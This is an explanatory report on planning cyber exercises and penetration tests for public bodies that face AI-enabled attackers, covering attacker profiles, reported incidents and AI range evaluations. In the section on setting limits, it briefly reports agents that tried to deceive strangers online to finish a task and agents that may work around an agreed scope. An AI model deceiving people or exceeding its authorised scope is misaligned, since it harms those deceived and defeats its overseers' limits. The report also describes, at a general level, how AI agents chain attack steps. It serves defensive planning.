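# Red-teaming and exercises for AI-enabled cyber attacks on public-sector systems

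## What cyber exercises, red teams and AI attackers are

A cyber exercise is a rehearsal for an attack on computer systems. An organisation imagines an attack, or authorises someone to carry one out within limits, and watches how its staff and systems cope. The people or software authorised to act as the attacker are the red team, and the defenders are the blue team. According to *Penetration Testing*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies formalised red team exercises, and the commercial testing industry later drew on them.

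Public bodies, meaning government departments, agencies, local authorities and other publicly run organisations, have tested themselves in these ways for years. An AI agent, which is an AI model that has a goal and tools and chooses its own steps towards the goal, can now play the attacker in these tests. Real intruders use agents too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to numerous incidents at federal, state and local bodies involving agentic offensive frameworks, its term for software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. According to CISA, these frameworks add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. If that is right, the established kinds of test still fit, but the attacker in them is often far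 too slow to represent one using AI.

### The kinds of test

The tabletop exercise is the cheapest type. Officials discuss how they would respond to an unfolding scenario, without touching live systems. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) sets out the usual form for US federal agencies. A facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions, and a data collector records what people decide. In more elaborate versions, the organisers also introduce new events, called injects. The exercise takes two to four hours for senior staff and up to eight for technical staff, after at least a month of planning, or three months for a large event. It shows whether people know which decisions are theirs and whether the written plan makes sense to those who must follow it. But participants only describe what they would do, so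 the exercise cannot test, for example, a network manager's claim that isolating a server takes ten minutes.

In an incident response drill, staff carry out the real steps of detecting an attack, containing it and recovering from it, usually in a simulated setting. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), uses "drill" for practising one function in a single organisation and "functional exercise" for a wider rehearsal of several functions. A public body's incident response drill may be either. Grance and colleagues put the length of a functional exercise at several hours to several days, so it takes operational staff away from their normal work for longer than most tabletops. Controllers typically work from a master list of events that keeps the players within set boundaries, so the simulated attacker does not adapt to what the defenders do. A drill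 also cannot show whether an attacker could have broken in.

In a live-fire exercise, a red team attacks a cyber range, a simulated network for practice or testing, while a blue team defends it in real time. This is the best way to see whether defenders can find and stop an attacker who adapts to them, but it is expensive because the organisers must build the range and staff both sides. According to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026), Crossed Swords, which a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre runs in Tallinn, drew more than 250 participants from over 40 countries for five days in November 2026. A range is only a model of a network, so it will not include forgotten servers or accounts that nobody closed unless the builders knew to add them.

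A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a public body's systems to find their weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, specifies that the tester uses the same tools and techniques as an adversary might. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), says most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one alone. The results depend heavily on the tester's starting access, which can range from none to an ordinary user's account or an administrator's.

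NIST describes penetration testing as so labour-intensive and expensive that once a year may be sufficient. Besides the tester's fee, a test requires work from the organisation's own staff. *How to do penetration tests*, from the UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, instructs staff to create temporary credentials, notify service providers and agree who may receive the report, and advises meeting the lead tester at the end of each day. A test can also damage the systems it examines. A clean result shows only that this tester did not get in during the days available and within the rules of engagement (the written agreement on what a tester may touch, may do and must stop doing). NIST notes that a malicious attacker can take as long as necessary and has no such rules.

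A red team exercise uses the methods of a penetration test, but its purpose is to learn how much damage an adversary could do and whether anyone would notice. In what NIST calls covert testing, senior management gives permission but the IT staff do not know that the attack is a test. The US federal security control *CA-8 Penetration Testing* allows for deceiving staff by e-mail, by telephone or in conversation as well as attacking machines. Covert testing is slow and costs more than an open test because the team has to avoid being noticed. It is also a poor way to compile a list of faults, because the team normally gets in through the most basic weakness it can find and leaves the others unexamined.

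### How an AI agent attacks a network

A language model on its own only produces text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on how researchers turned such models into attackers. Early systems such as PentestGPT could reason about what to try next, but a person had to type each command and report the result back to the model. Agents removed the need for that person by connecting the model to tools, a feedback loop and a memory.

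In a test, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The organiser gives the agent a goal and some starting access, for example an ordinary staff account and the task of reaching the payroll records.
2. The model writes a command, perhaps to list the machines which that account can reach.
3. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output to the model as text.
4. The model processes the output, stores anything useful in its notes and writes the next command. If one route is closed, it tries another.
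5. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget of time or money, or a person stops it.

The stages are the same as in a human penetration test. He et al. list them as reconnaissance (finding out what is there), scanning for weaknesses, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), privilege escalation (gaining more permissions, such as an administrator's), lateral movement (moving from machine to machine) and reporting.

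A single agent tends to lose track of a long job, so developers often put several under a supervising agent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, ARTEMIS, and tests it on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The supervisor keeps a task list and gives each task to a sub-agent with instructions written for that task. When a session has produced too much text for the model to handle, the software summarises progress, clears the model's working memory and resumes from the summary. A separate module triages reported findings, which means sorting them by whether they are real and how much they matter. It checks that each finding is relevant and that it can reproduce the result. On average, just under three sub-agents worked at a time, with a peak of eight. Using models from 2025,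 ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten human professionals in the study.

Each agent in such a system also has its own permissions, according to guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies that the law firm Reed Smith summarises in *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*. For a test organiser, these permissions matter at least as much as the model, because the agent chooses its own steps but can take only those that its tools and accounts allow.

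Agents differ from two older kinds of automation, vulnerability scanners and scripted attack simulations. A vulnerability scanner compares what it detects on each machine with a database of known weaknesses. It is quick, but NIST warns that it often raises false alarms and that it rates each weakness in isolation, so several "low risk" weaknesses may together let an attacker in without the output showing it. A scripted attack simulation plays out a fixed series of attacker moves to see which ones the defences catch. Because the series is the same each time, it is useful for comparing results from month to month, but it can't adapt when the network differs from what the script's writer expected. An agent bases each move on the previous result, so it can chain small weaknesses together, and two runs from the same starting point may go differently.

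A product labelled an "AI agent" may do none of this. In the university study, the simpler agents mostly submitted findings like those a scanner would produce, and one of them, OpenAI's Codex, stopped in under 20 minutes. Another system, Incalmo, stalled during reconnaissance because its task plan was too rigid, and it found nothing. Lin and colleagues saw large differences between systems running the same model and attributed them to the software around the model. A buyer should therefore ask to see a chain of steps that the product worked out for itself on an unfamiliar network.

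### Four roles for AI in a test

An organiser who promises "an exercise with AI" could mean any of four things, and they carry very different risks.

A tabletop exercise can include an AI attack as an event in the scenario. For example, the facilitator announces that an automated attacker has taken over a staff account and is moving through the network faster than the on-call team can follow. No AI model has to run, so any public body that can hold a tabletop exercise can do this. It is the easiest way to start following CISA's advice to rehearse response plans for such attacks.

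An AI model can decide the attacker's moves in an exercise. The organisers give the model the defenders' latest decision, the model proposes what the attacker does next, and the facilitator relays that to the room. FEMA notes that the consequences of players' actions in a game can be scripted beforehand or decided during play. A model makes the second option practical without an experienced attacker present. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) recommends AI-generated opponents for training young officers because real adversaries constantly change and adapt. It attaches conditions, including trained instructors and continuing evaluation. These seem right, because a model in this role can't damage any systems but may well invent a move that no attacker could make, which would teach officials the wrong lesson.

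An AI agent can be the live attacker on a network, using working tools against a cyber range, a staging environment (a separate copy of a system, without real users or data) or the systems the public depends on. Military training has moved in this direction. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the 2026 event added agents to its offensive training, and *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) described NATO operators building and deploying agents in a 2026 exercise. On a real network, an agent's mistakes have consequences outside the exercise.

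Finally, AI can be the system under attack, such as a department's own chatbot. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two tabletop exercises of this kind that CISA ran with companies and foreign partners. Protecting AI systems is a separate field, so the rest of this report covers AI on the attacking side, whether it is written into the exercise script, chooses the attacker's moves or operates live on the network.

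### What sets public bodies apart

Most testing guidance would suit a bank as well as a ministry, but some conditions in public bodies change what testers can safely do and what happens to their findings.

Many public-sector systems are old. The UK government has a risk framework for legacy IT, which the National Audit Office, the body that scrutinises public spending, covers in an appendix to *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), its guide for audit committees. NIST cautions that some scans can make older systems fail. An AI agent that probes freely could therefore take down a fragile server before exploiting anything. Industrial equipment carries a similar risk. Turner, writing for the news site DIGIT, reported an NCSC warning that testers without the relevant expertise could unintentionally disrupt operational systems, with real-world consequences.

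Many public services, such as ambulance dispatch and benefit payments, also have no substitute, so testers tend to use staging environments or work during quiet hours. Decisions in an exercise are also harder, because disconnecting a system to contain an intruder may hurt the public more than the intruder has so far.

Public bodies often share suppliers, so a weakness in one body's hosted software may also exist in others'. The UK government's service manual, in *Penetration testing* (2016), tells teams that find a weakness affecting another organisation to contact its security lead or inform the NCSC. Sharing also complicates permission, because a council that authorises an attack on its own application cannot consent on behalf of the platform's other users.

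Authority can also be split between organisations. A finance department may own a payroll system that a contractor operates under security rules from a central ministry, and in an emergency it may be unclear which of them can order a shutdown. CISA advises organisations to identify system owners and designate people to carry out preapproved containment actions. An afternoon's tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to check whether they have done so.

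Because money is tight, public bodies tend to treat NIST's "once a year may be sufficient" as the maximum for penetration tests. NIST also recommends cheaper, regular scanning between tests, which may be most of what a small authority can afford.

Public bodies also have duties of openness. In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request information that public authorities hold, subject to exemptions. Even the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide*, which is guidance for buyers of penetration tests, carries a notice that it is exempt. A report that lists unrepaired weaknesses is far more sensitive, so a public body needs to know before the test starts which parts it could lawfully withhold.

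### Official programmes

A public body seldom has to start from nothing. The main official schemes include:

- United States: the CISA Tabletop Exercise Package, for which CISA (2023) wrote a step-by-step planner's handbook. Planners should confirm with the agency that it still supports the package.
- United Kingdom, penetration testing: CHECK, under which companies with NCSC assurance test public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure.
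- United Kingdom, assurance: GovAssure, the government's scheme for reviewing the cyber security of departments' critical systems.
- United Kingdom, exercises: the National Exercising Programme, which covers emergencies of all kinds and which the Cabinet Office supports with its *Exercising Good Practice Guidance*.
- European Union: Cyber Europe, the EU cybersecurity agency's exercise, which Latvia's defence ministry announced for 10 and 11 June 2026, with rail, ports and shipping as its theme, in *Latvijas pārstāvji piedalīsies Eiropas mēroga kibermācībās "Cyber Europe 2026"* (2026).

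## Deciding what kind of AI attacker to simulate

An attacker profile is a short written description, usually no more than a page, of the adversary that a test will imitate. Organisers should agree on it before they write a scenario or hire a tester. Otherwise a facilitator may invent an AI that can do anything, and officials who lose to it will learn little about their own agency. A profile for an AI attacker needs five settings:

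- Goal: what the attacker is after, for example a copy of the tax records, a ransom or long-term access for spying.
- Starting access: for example none, an ordinary user's account or a supplier's credentials.
- Speed: the time between two named events, such as the first contact with the network and control of an administrator's account.
- Simultaneous targets: how many organisations the attacker is working on at once, and how many routes into each.
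- Noise: how many traces the attacker leaves, such as failed sign-ins or bursts of traffic.

The organisers should note beside each value the incident or experiment it came from and the date. Reviewers can then challenge the value, and next year's organisers can see which values may be out of date.

### What recent attacks imply for the settings

In the early case, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model for an espionage campaign. Anthropic judged them to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that did not work. The case supports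 a profile with espionage as the goal, dozens of simultaneous targets and a person who approves the main steps. It also suggests that a realistic AI attacker should sometimes fail, so a facilitator can let it chase a false lead.

A year later such tools were in wide use. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 named five agentic offensive frameworks that the agency had seen intruders use: ARTEX (not to be confused with ARTEMIS, the system in the university study), Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA did not publish how many public bodies were affected, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The article also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and others, but it does not report that AI played a part in each, so a planner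 should not count them as evidence about AI attackers.

The CISA alert is most useful for two of the settings, the attacker's starting access and its noise. CISA wants organisations to rehearse for attacks through public-facing systems, compromised identities, misuse of the permissions that let programs talk to each other, and exposed credentials, any of which can serve as the starting access. It also tells defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. An exercise can show the blue team these signs.

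If CISA is right that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, last year's stolen-password scenario is still usable once someone has rewritten the timeline. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further. But there are some signs that CISA's claim may not always hold. Greig cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers used Cairn to find what was allegedly a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaking into universities in Asia. CISA's claim is a good guide for an exercise this year, but a weaker one for a system that must stay secure for five years.

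#### Speed and starting access

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) reports that a group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, and in some cases went from selecting a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Microsoft tracks the group as Storm-0940 and links it to China. The three-hour figure is the one planners are most likely to encounter.

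The three-hour figure applies only "in some cases", so it describes the faster attacks in the campaign, and the Canadian Centre gives no average. The three hours run from when the attacker picks the target, which defenders cannot see, to when the attacker gains privileged access, before any theft or damage. Defenders therefore have less than three hours between the first suspicious sign-in and privileged access. Greig writes that Canadian officials dealt with these incidents, but the bulletin does not place the victims in Canada.

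The same group's activity also helps in choosing the simulated attacker's starting access. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up a compromise of ConnectWise, an IT supplier, and then abused application credentials in the cloud accounts of other organisations. These credentials belong to software, so there is no user to notice an odd sign-in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reports that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, which are individual customers' separate spaces in a cloud service. Most of these attempts may have failed, but government was among the sectors the group targeted. A public body that has only tested against outsiders with no existing access should therefore try a supplier's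 credentials as the starting access.

Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) describes a longer attack, a ransomware case investigated by Unit 42, the response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One attacker with a set of AI agents went from reconnaissance to extortion in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that a human crew would need about two weeks, more than thirty times as long. An exercise that gives defenders a week between the first alarm and the ransom note is therefore simulating the pace of a human crew.

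#### Targets and noise

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises the clearest example of a noisy attack, which Google described in November 2026. The hackers' system, which Google's analysts named exploit_agent, monitors security updates to widely used software, infers what weakness each update repairs and automatically exploits it. Google believes no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. The tools gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of forensic traces.

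Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, so this was not an attack on a government. It still matters to any public body with a website, because the system starts from a weakness in common software, whoever the victim is. It supports simulating an attacker who has no initial access, can target anyone running the software, and makes a lot of noise. The attacker's timeline starts when the software's maker publishes a fix. When fixes for two weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, though most did not work. Blue teams should expect many failed attempts and will need to pick out the one that succeeds.

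The Canadian Centre describes these attacks as less autonomous than Google does. Five days after Google's report, the Centre wrote in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) that cyber attacks are not yet fully autonomous, because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. In early December, Reyes reported the same about the class of tools in the FBI's latest warning (*FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government*, 2026). Google was describing one system and the other two were describing incidents in general, so all three may be right. Most profiles should include a person who picks the agency and the goal and then leaves the software to work. A good inject is to have that person change the goal halfway through, for instance from spying to extortion once the defenders have noticed the attack.

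According to the Canadian Centre's bulletin, much of the activity is noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect. The Centre expects attacks to become more targeted and harder to see as the technology improves. A noisy attacker is therefore right for a first exercise, but a profile reused in 2028 should probably be quieter.

#### Who the attackers are

Planners can learn little about who an attacker is from the tools they use. The Canadian Centre found ARTEX on about 46 per cent of the AI-enabled attack infrastructure it identified worldwide, CyberStrikeAI on 28 per cent and PentAGI on 14 per cent. ARTEX's developer closed its source code on 8 October 2026, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon, which Greig describes as one of China's prominent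 state-backed groups. The FBI, quoted by Greig, warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. Planners should therefore choose the simulated attacker's goal by asking what their agency holds and who would want it, since a tax office and a fisheries inspectorate may face very different attackers using the same framework.

Some well-publicised government cases give a planner few numbers. On 1 December 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that an AI-aided attack had compromised government data, according to AFP's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Canada Warns of Service Shutdowns After Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) had described a confirmed breach of Canada's export-permit system and a warning that services might shut down, with the use of AI still only suspected. These reports give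 planners a goal for the simulated attacker, stealing government data, and a hard decision for officials about switching off a service, but they don't show how fast or noisy the attacker should be. The reported autonomous attack on Taiwan's government may also suggest a scenario, but planners should take no figures from it unless they can trace them to a named investigator who examined the affected systems.

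### The upper end of capability

Incidents show only what attackers have chosen to do and defenders have noticed. The best public evidence of what the strongest models can do comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

In many ranges, the designers leave a route to the goal for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range with no deliberate route. The range is an enterprise network that went through threat modelling, which means working out beforehand how an attacker might get in, and a review of its security design. A model that succeeds has therefore found a path that the builders missed. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company network, and no model completed it until Claude Mythos Preview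 did in April 2026.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models with safeguards off and no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models access inside the network that AISI had not intended. Under those conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

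Each of the three caveats affects a different part of an attacker profile. Because the models had unintended internal access, the result fits a profile in which the attacker already has a foothold, such as a compromised laptop. It does not show that the models could have broken in from the internet.

Because there were no defenders, a planner cannot use the result to judge how noisy the attacker would be. A competent team could notice and cut off a noisy intruder within five hours. A separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the testing company Irregular, suggests that stealth has lagged behind other skills. It compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate sets of tasks. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion. A planner who wants to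 simulate the strongest plausible attacker should therefore raise its skill level before reducing its noise.

A test with the safeguards turned off gives the attacker more help than a member of the public could get. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its restrictions on cyber attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals will hinder an ordinary criminal with a public account, but a long-term profile should also allow for an attacker who has obtained a similarly capable model without such safeguards.

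Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's findings. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations define "hardened" differently and gave the model different starting positions. OpenAI also uses the word in defining its "Critical" cyber threshold. One way for a model to meet that threshold is to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Officials who read that a model is "Critical", or that a network is "hardened", should ask what it was tested against.

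Planners should set the simulated attacker's capability and speed separately, because a stronger model won't necessarily attack faster. The fastest Zero Energy run took longer than Storm-0940's quickest intrusions, which relied on less capable tools, but the tasks were different. Storm-0940 could try hundreds of organisations and move fast where it found a weak account, while the Astra models had to find a way through one well-built network.

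### Today's attackers or the strongest model

There are good reasons to simulate the attackers that agencies face now. The Canadian Centre lists ordinary weaknesses: poorly protected accounts, excessive access, exposed systems, unpatched software and gaps in monitoring. An attacker using a common framework will get into an agency with these weaknesses. A test with a stronger model might only reveal a more sophisticated way in, and staff could then spend the repair budget on an obscure flaw while the supplier's account stays open to attack. Simulating current attackers also tests the alarms fairly. If the blue team misses a simulated attacker that is much quieter than ARTEX, the exercise won't show whether the team would have caught ARTEX.

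The opposing view is that a test result has to last. Many public bodies run one penetration test a year and need months to fix the problems it finds, so a test in December 2026 may still be the latest evidence in the autumn of 2027. In the eight months before December 2026, the best models on AISI's ranges went from beating a small, weak network to beating a well-defended one with no planted route. The NCSC seems to take this seriously. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports its message that they must reassess their resilience now. Computing cost is not much of an obstacle at $168 a run, and the people who prepare the test, supervise it and check the findings will cost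 far more.

Using "the strongest model" can be difficult because the model may refuse much of the work if the tester has an ordinary account. The agency may then take a clean report as proof that it can withstand the best AI available, so the report should state which model the tester used and whether its safeguards were on. Firm limits are also more important with a more capable agent, since it has more ways to leave the agreed scope.

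The choice should depend on what the agency wants to learn. Tabletop exercises and incident response drills test people and alarms, so it is better to base the simulated attacker on recorded ones, whose speed and noise come from real incidents. A penetration test looks for ways in, and a stronger tester will usually find more of them, so it is better to use the strongest AI model that the agency can use safely. However, an agency that already knows it has exposed servers and old accounts should fix those first, since even a weak attacker would use them.

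### An example profile for a mid-sized agency

Take a fictional licensing agency with 900 staff. It keeps its e-mail and documents in a commercial cloud service, runs a public portal for applications and buys backups from a supplier that also serves other agencies. Its security team works office hours, with one analyst on call at night. An old server holds the case files, and the agency can't replace it this year. The agency wants to run a tabletop exercise first and a drill a few months later, and its organisers write this profile for both:

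| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the personal records of licence holders, then demand money to keep them private | Extortion in the case that Business of Tech retells |
| Starting access | The credentials that the backup supplier's software uses in the agency's cloud | The ConnectWise compromise, from Microsoft |
| Speed | Administrator's rights in the cloud three hours after the first sign-in, and a ransom demand within ten | Fast cases from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and Business of Tech |
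| Simultaneous targets | Many of the supplier's other customers, with three routes into this agency at once | Sign-in attempts at over 2,250 tenants, from EconoTimes, and CISA on the variety of attack paths |
| Noise | High: bursts of failed sign-ins, one disabled security tool, unusual outgoing traffic | Warning signs from CISA |

The organisers should mark which of these values are judgements. The choice of three routes is arbitrary, since CISA mentions a wider variety of paths but doesn't count them. Combining the supplier's credentials with the three-hour figure is also an assumption. The organisers start timing at the first sign-in, which slightly favours the defenders because the real figure includes the time before it. They deliberately chose the fast end of the range because a slower attacker would not strain the night arrangements.

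The organisers then turn the profile into a timeline. For example, the first sign-in might come at 17:30 on a Thursday, just after the security team has gone home. The attacker will have administrator's rights at 20:30 and will send the ransom demand by 03:30. An alarm goes off at 17:55, and the on-call analyst confirms at 18:45 that it is real. Finding out who is responsible for the backup software takes until 19:30, and reaching the one director who can order its disconnection takes until 20:40. The agency is ten minutes too late, although the same delays would not have mattered against an attacker who took two weeks. If the director had approved the disconnection in advance, the analyst could have carried it out at 19:30, an hour before the attacker gained administrator's rights.

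Officials often overlook how the setting for simultaneous targets affects an agency's ability to get help. If the supplier's other customers are under attack on the same evening, its helpdesk will be busy, and so will the outside firms that the agency would normally call. Greig notes that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The exercise should therefore include an inject in which a phone call for help goes unanswered.

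Once the team can handle this version, the organisers can make the attack quieter without changing anything else. They remove the failed sign-ins and the disabled tool and keep two faint signs: a sign-in from an unfamiliar place and a new credential on an existing account. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to monitor for both. Changing one setting at a time lets the agency tell whether the team failed because the attack was quieter.

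The agency needs a separate attacker profile for its penetration test. The attacker is the strongest model that the tester can use with the agency's consent, and it starts from an ordinary staff account in a staging environment that includes a copy of the old case-file server. Its goal is to reach the case files by any route within the rules of engagement. A three-hour limit would be too short, because even the fastest Zero Energy run took more than five hours. The organisers allow a full day for each run and pay for several, since a single run is a poor guide to what the next would find.

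The organisers should review both profiles before every test, and sooner if the agency changes its supplier or moves a system to the cloud. An official alert about quieter attackers, or a measured time well under three hours, would also be a reason to change the values.

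## Choosing the tester and setting limits on the AI agent

Once the attacker profile is agreed, a public body has to decide who will play the attacker and what the attacker may not do. The limits need more thought when the attacker is an AI agent, because a human tester who reaches the edge of the agreed scope will usually stop and call someone, whereas an agent may keep looking for a way around it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a UK government test in July 2026 in which agents tried to deceive strangers on the internet to finish a task, though nobody had told them to.

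### Who should run the test

The usual candidates are an in-house team, a national cyber agency, a private firm and an AI evaluator, meaning an organisation such as AISI that measures what AI models can do. They differ roughly as follows:

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Cost | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Low, since colleagues run the systems | Knows the network, but may share its blind spots | Mostly salaries, so repeat tests are cheap | Usually an ordinary commercial account |
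| National cyber agency | High, except for its own parent department | Sees attacks across government | Often free, but with a queue | Sometimes restricted models, if the government allows it |
| Private firm | Depends on the contract | Varies widely between firms | Usually the highest fee | Depends on the firm's agreement with a developer |
| AI evaluator | Independent of the public body, less so of AI developers | Expert in models, less so in old government systems | Rarely for hire | The best, sometimes with safeguards off |

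A tester's lack of independence can easily go unnoticed. An in-house team may go easy on a system its colleagues built. A firm that also sells monitoring software profits from finding faults that its product would fix, and a firm that hopes to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient. A contract can partly address these conflicts by barring the tester from selling the repairs and requiring that the findings go to someone other than the system's owner, such as the audit committee.

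AI evaluators depend on developers for early access to models and for permission to switch off the filters. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as the non-profit METR, and ask why they don't use established security firms. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), so it could hardly give an independent verdict on that department's own network. Most public bodies will use evaluators' published results to choose a model and then find someone else to run it.

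For most councils and mid-sized agencies, the tester will be a private firm, watched by in-house staff who know which servers are fragile. The firm should have experience with AI agents as well as penetration testing, because a good human tester may never have had to contain software that chooses its own next step. The in-house staff can then run cheaper repeat tests between the firm's visits.

### CISA and access to Claude Mythos

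A national agency may not have access to the strongest models. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and instead gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations. According to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), some US government agencies had the model by April 2026, but CISA did not.

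CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Technology leaders at other agencies also complained about the lack of guidance, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials had also discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026).

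*US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three people who told Reuters that CISA was using Mythos by July to look for flaws in government code. CISA has said almost nothing on the record about this work. Searching code can find faults before an attacker does, but it doesn't test a network's accounts and settings or the people who defend it, so a federal agency should not count it as a penetration test.

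Governments can also withdraw access to a model. In late June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that, days later, Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organisations with the US government's permission. A public body outside the United States that builds its annual test around a restricted American model could therefore lose access because of a decision in Washington. Any contract that names such a model should also name a substitute.

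Staffing may limit CISA more than AI models do. The agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), although its acting director had told employees it planned to hire. A state or local body that hopes CISA will test it should ask about the waiting time before cancelling a commercial contract.

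CISA's place in White House policy on AI is also unclear. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that in November it discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to give details of attacks without fear of legal consequences.

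At the start of that month, public discussion of the task force still left CISA out. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA has continued to give technical advice, including the alert of 30 November and joint guidance on AI test environments in October. The task force's announced role does not include testing systems, so a US public body should still go to CISA for help with a test.

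### What the written authorisation must contain

A penetration test is lawful only because someone with the right to do so has permitted it. The authorisation records that permission, and the rules of engagement set its limits. Between them, the two documents should cover:

- Legal authority: the name and post of the official who grants permission, and the power under which they do it. Without valid permission the tester may be committing a crime, under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in the UK or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States.
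- Systems in scope: exact addresses, domains, accounts and cloud tenants. "The agency's network" is too vague for a person, and worse for software that moves from machine to machine.
- Systems out of scope: a list by name of everything that connects to the target but that the agent must leave alone, such as the live copy of a system whose staging environment is under test.
- Third-party suppliers: written consent from each supplier whose systems the agent may touch. Large cloud providers publish rules on what customers may test.
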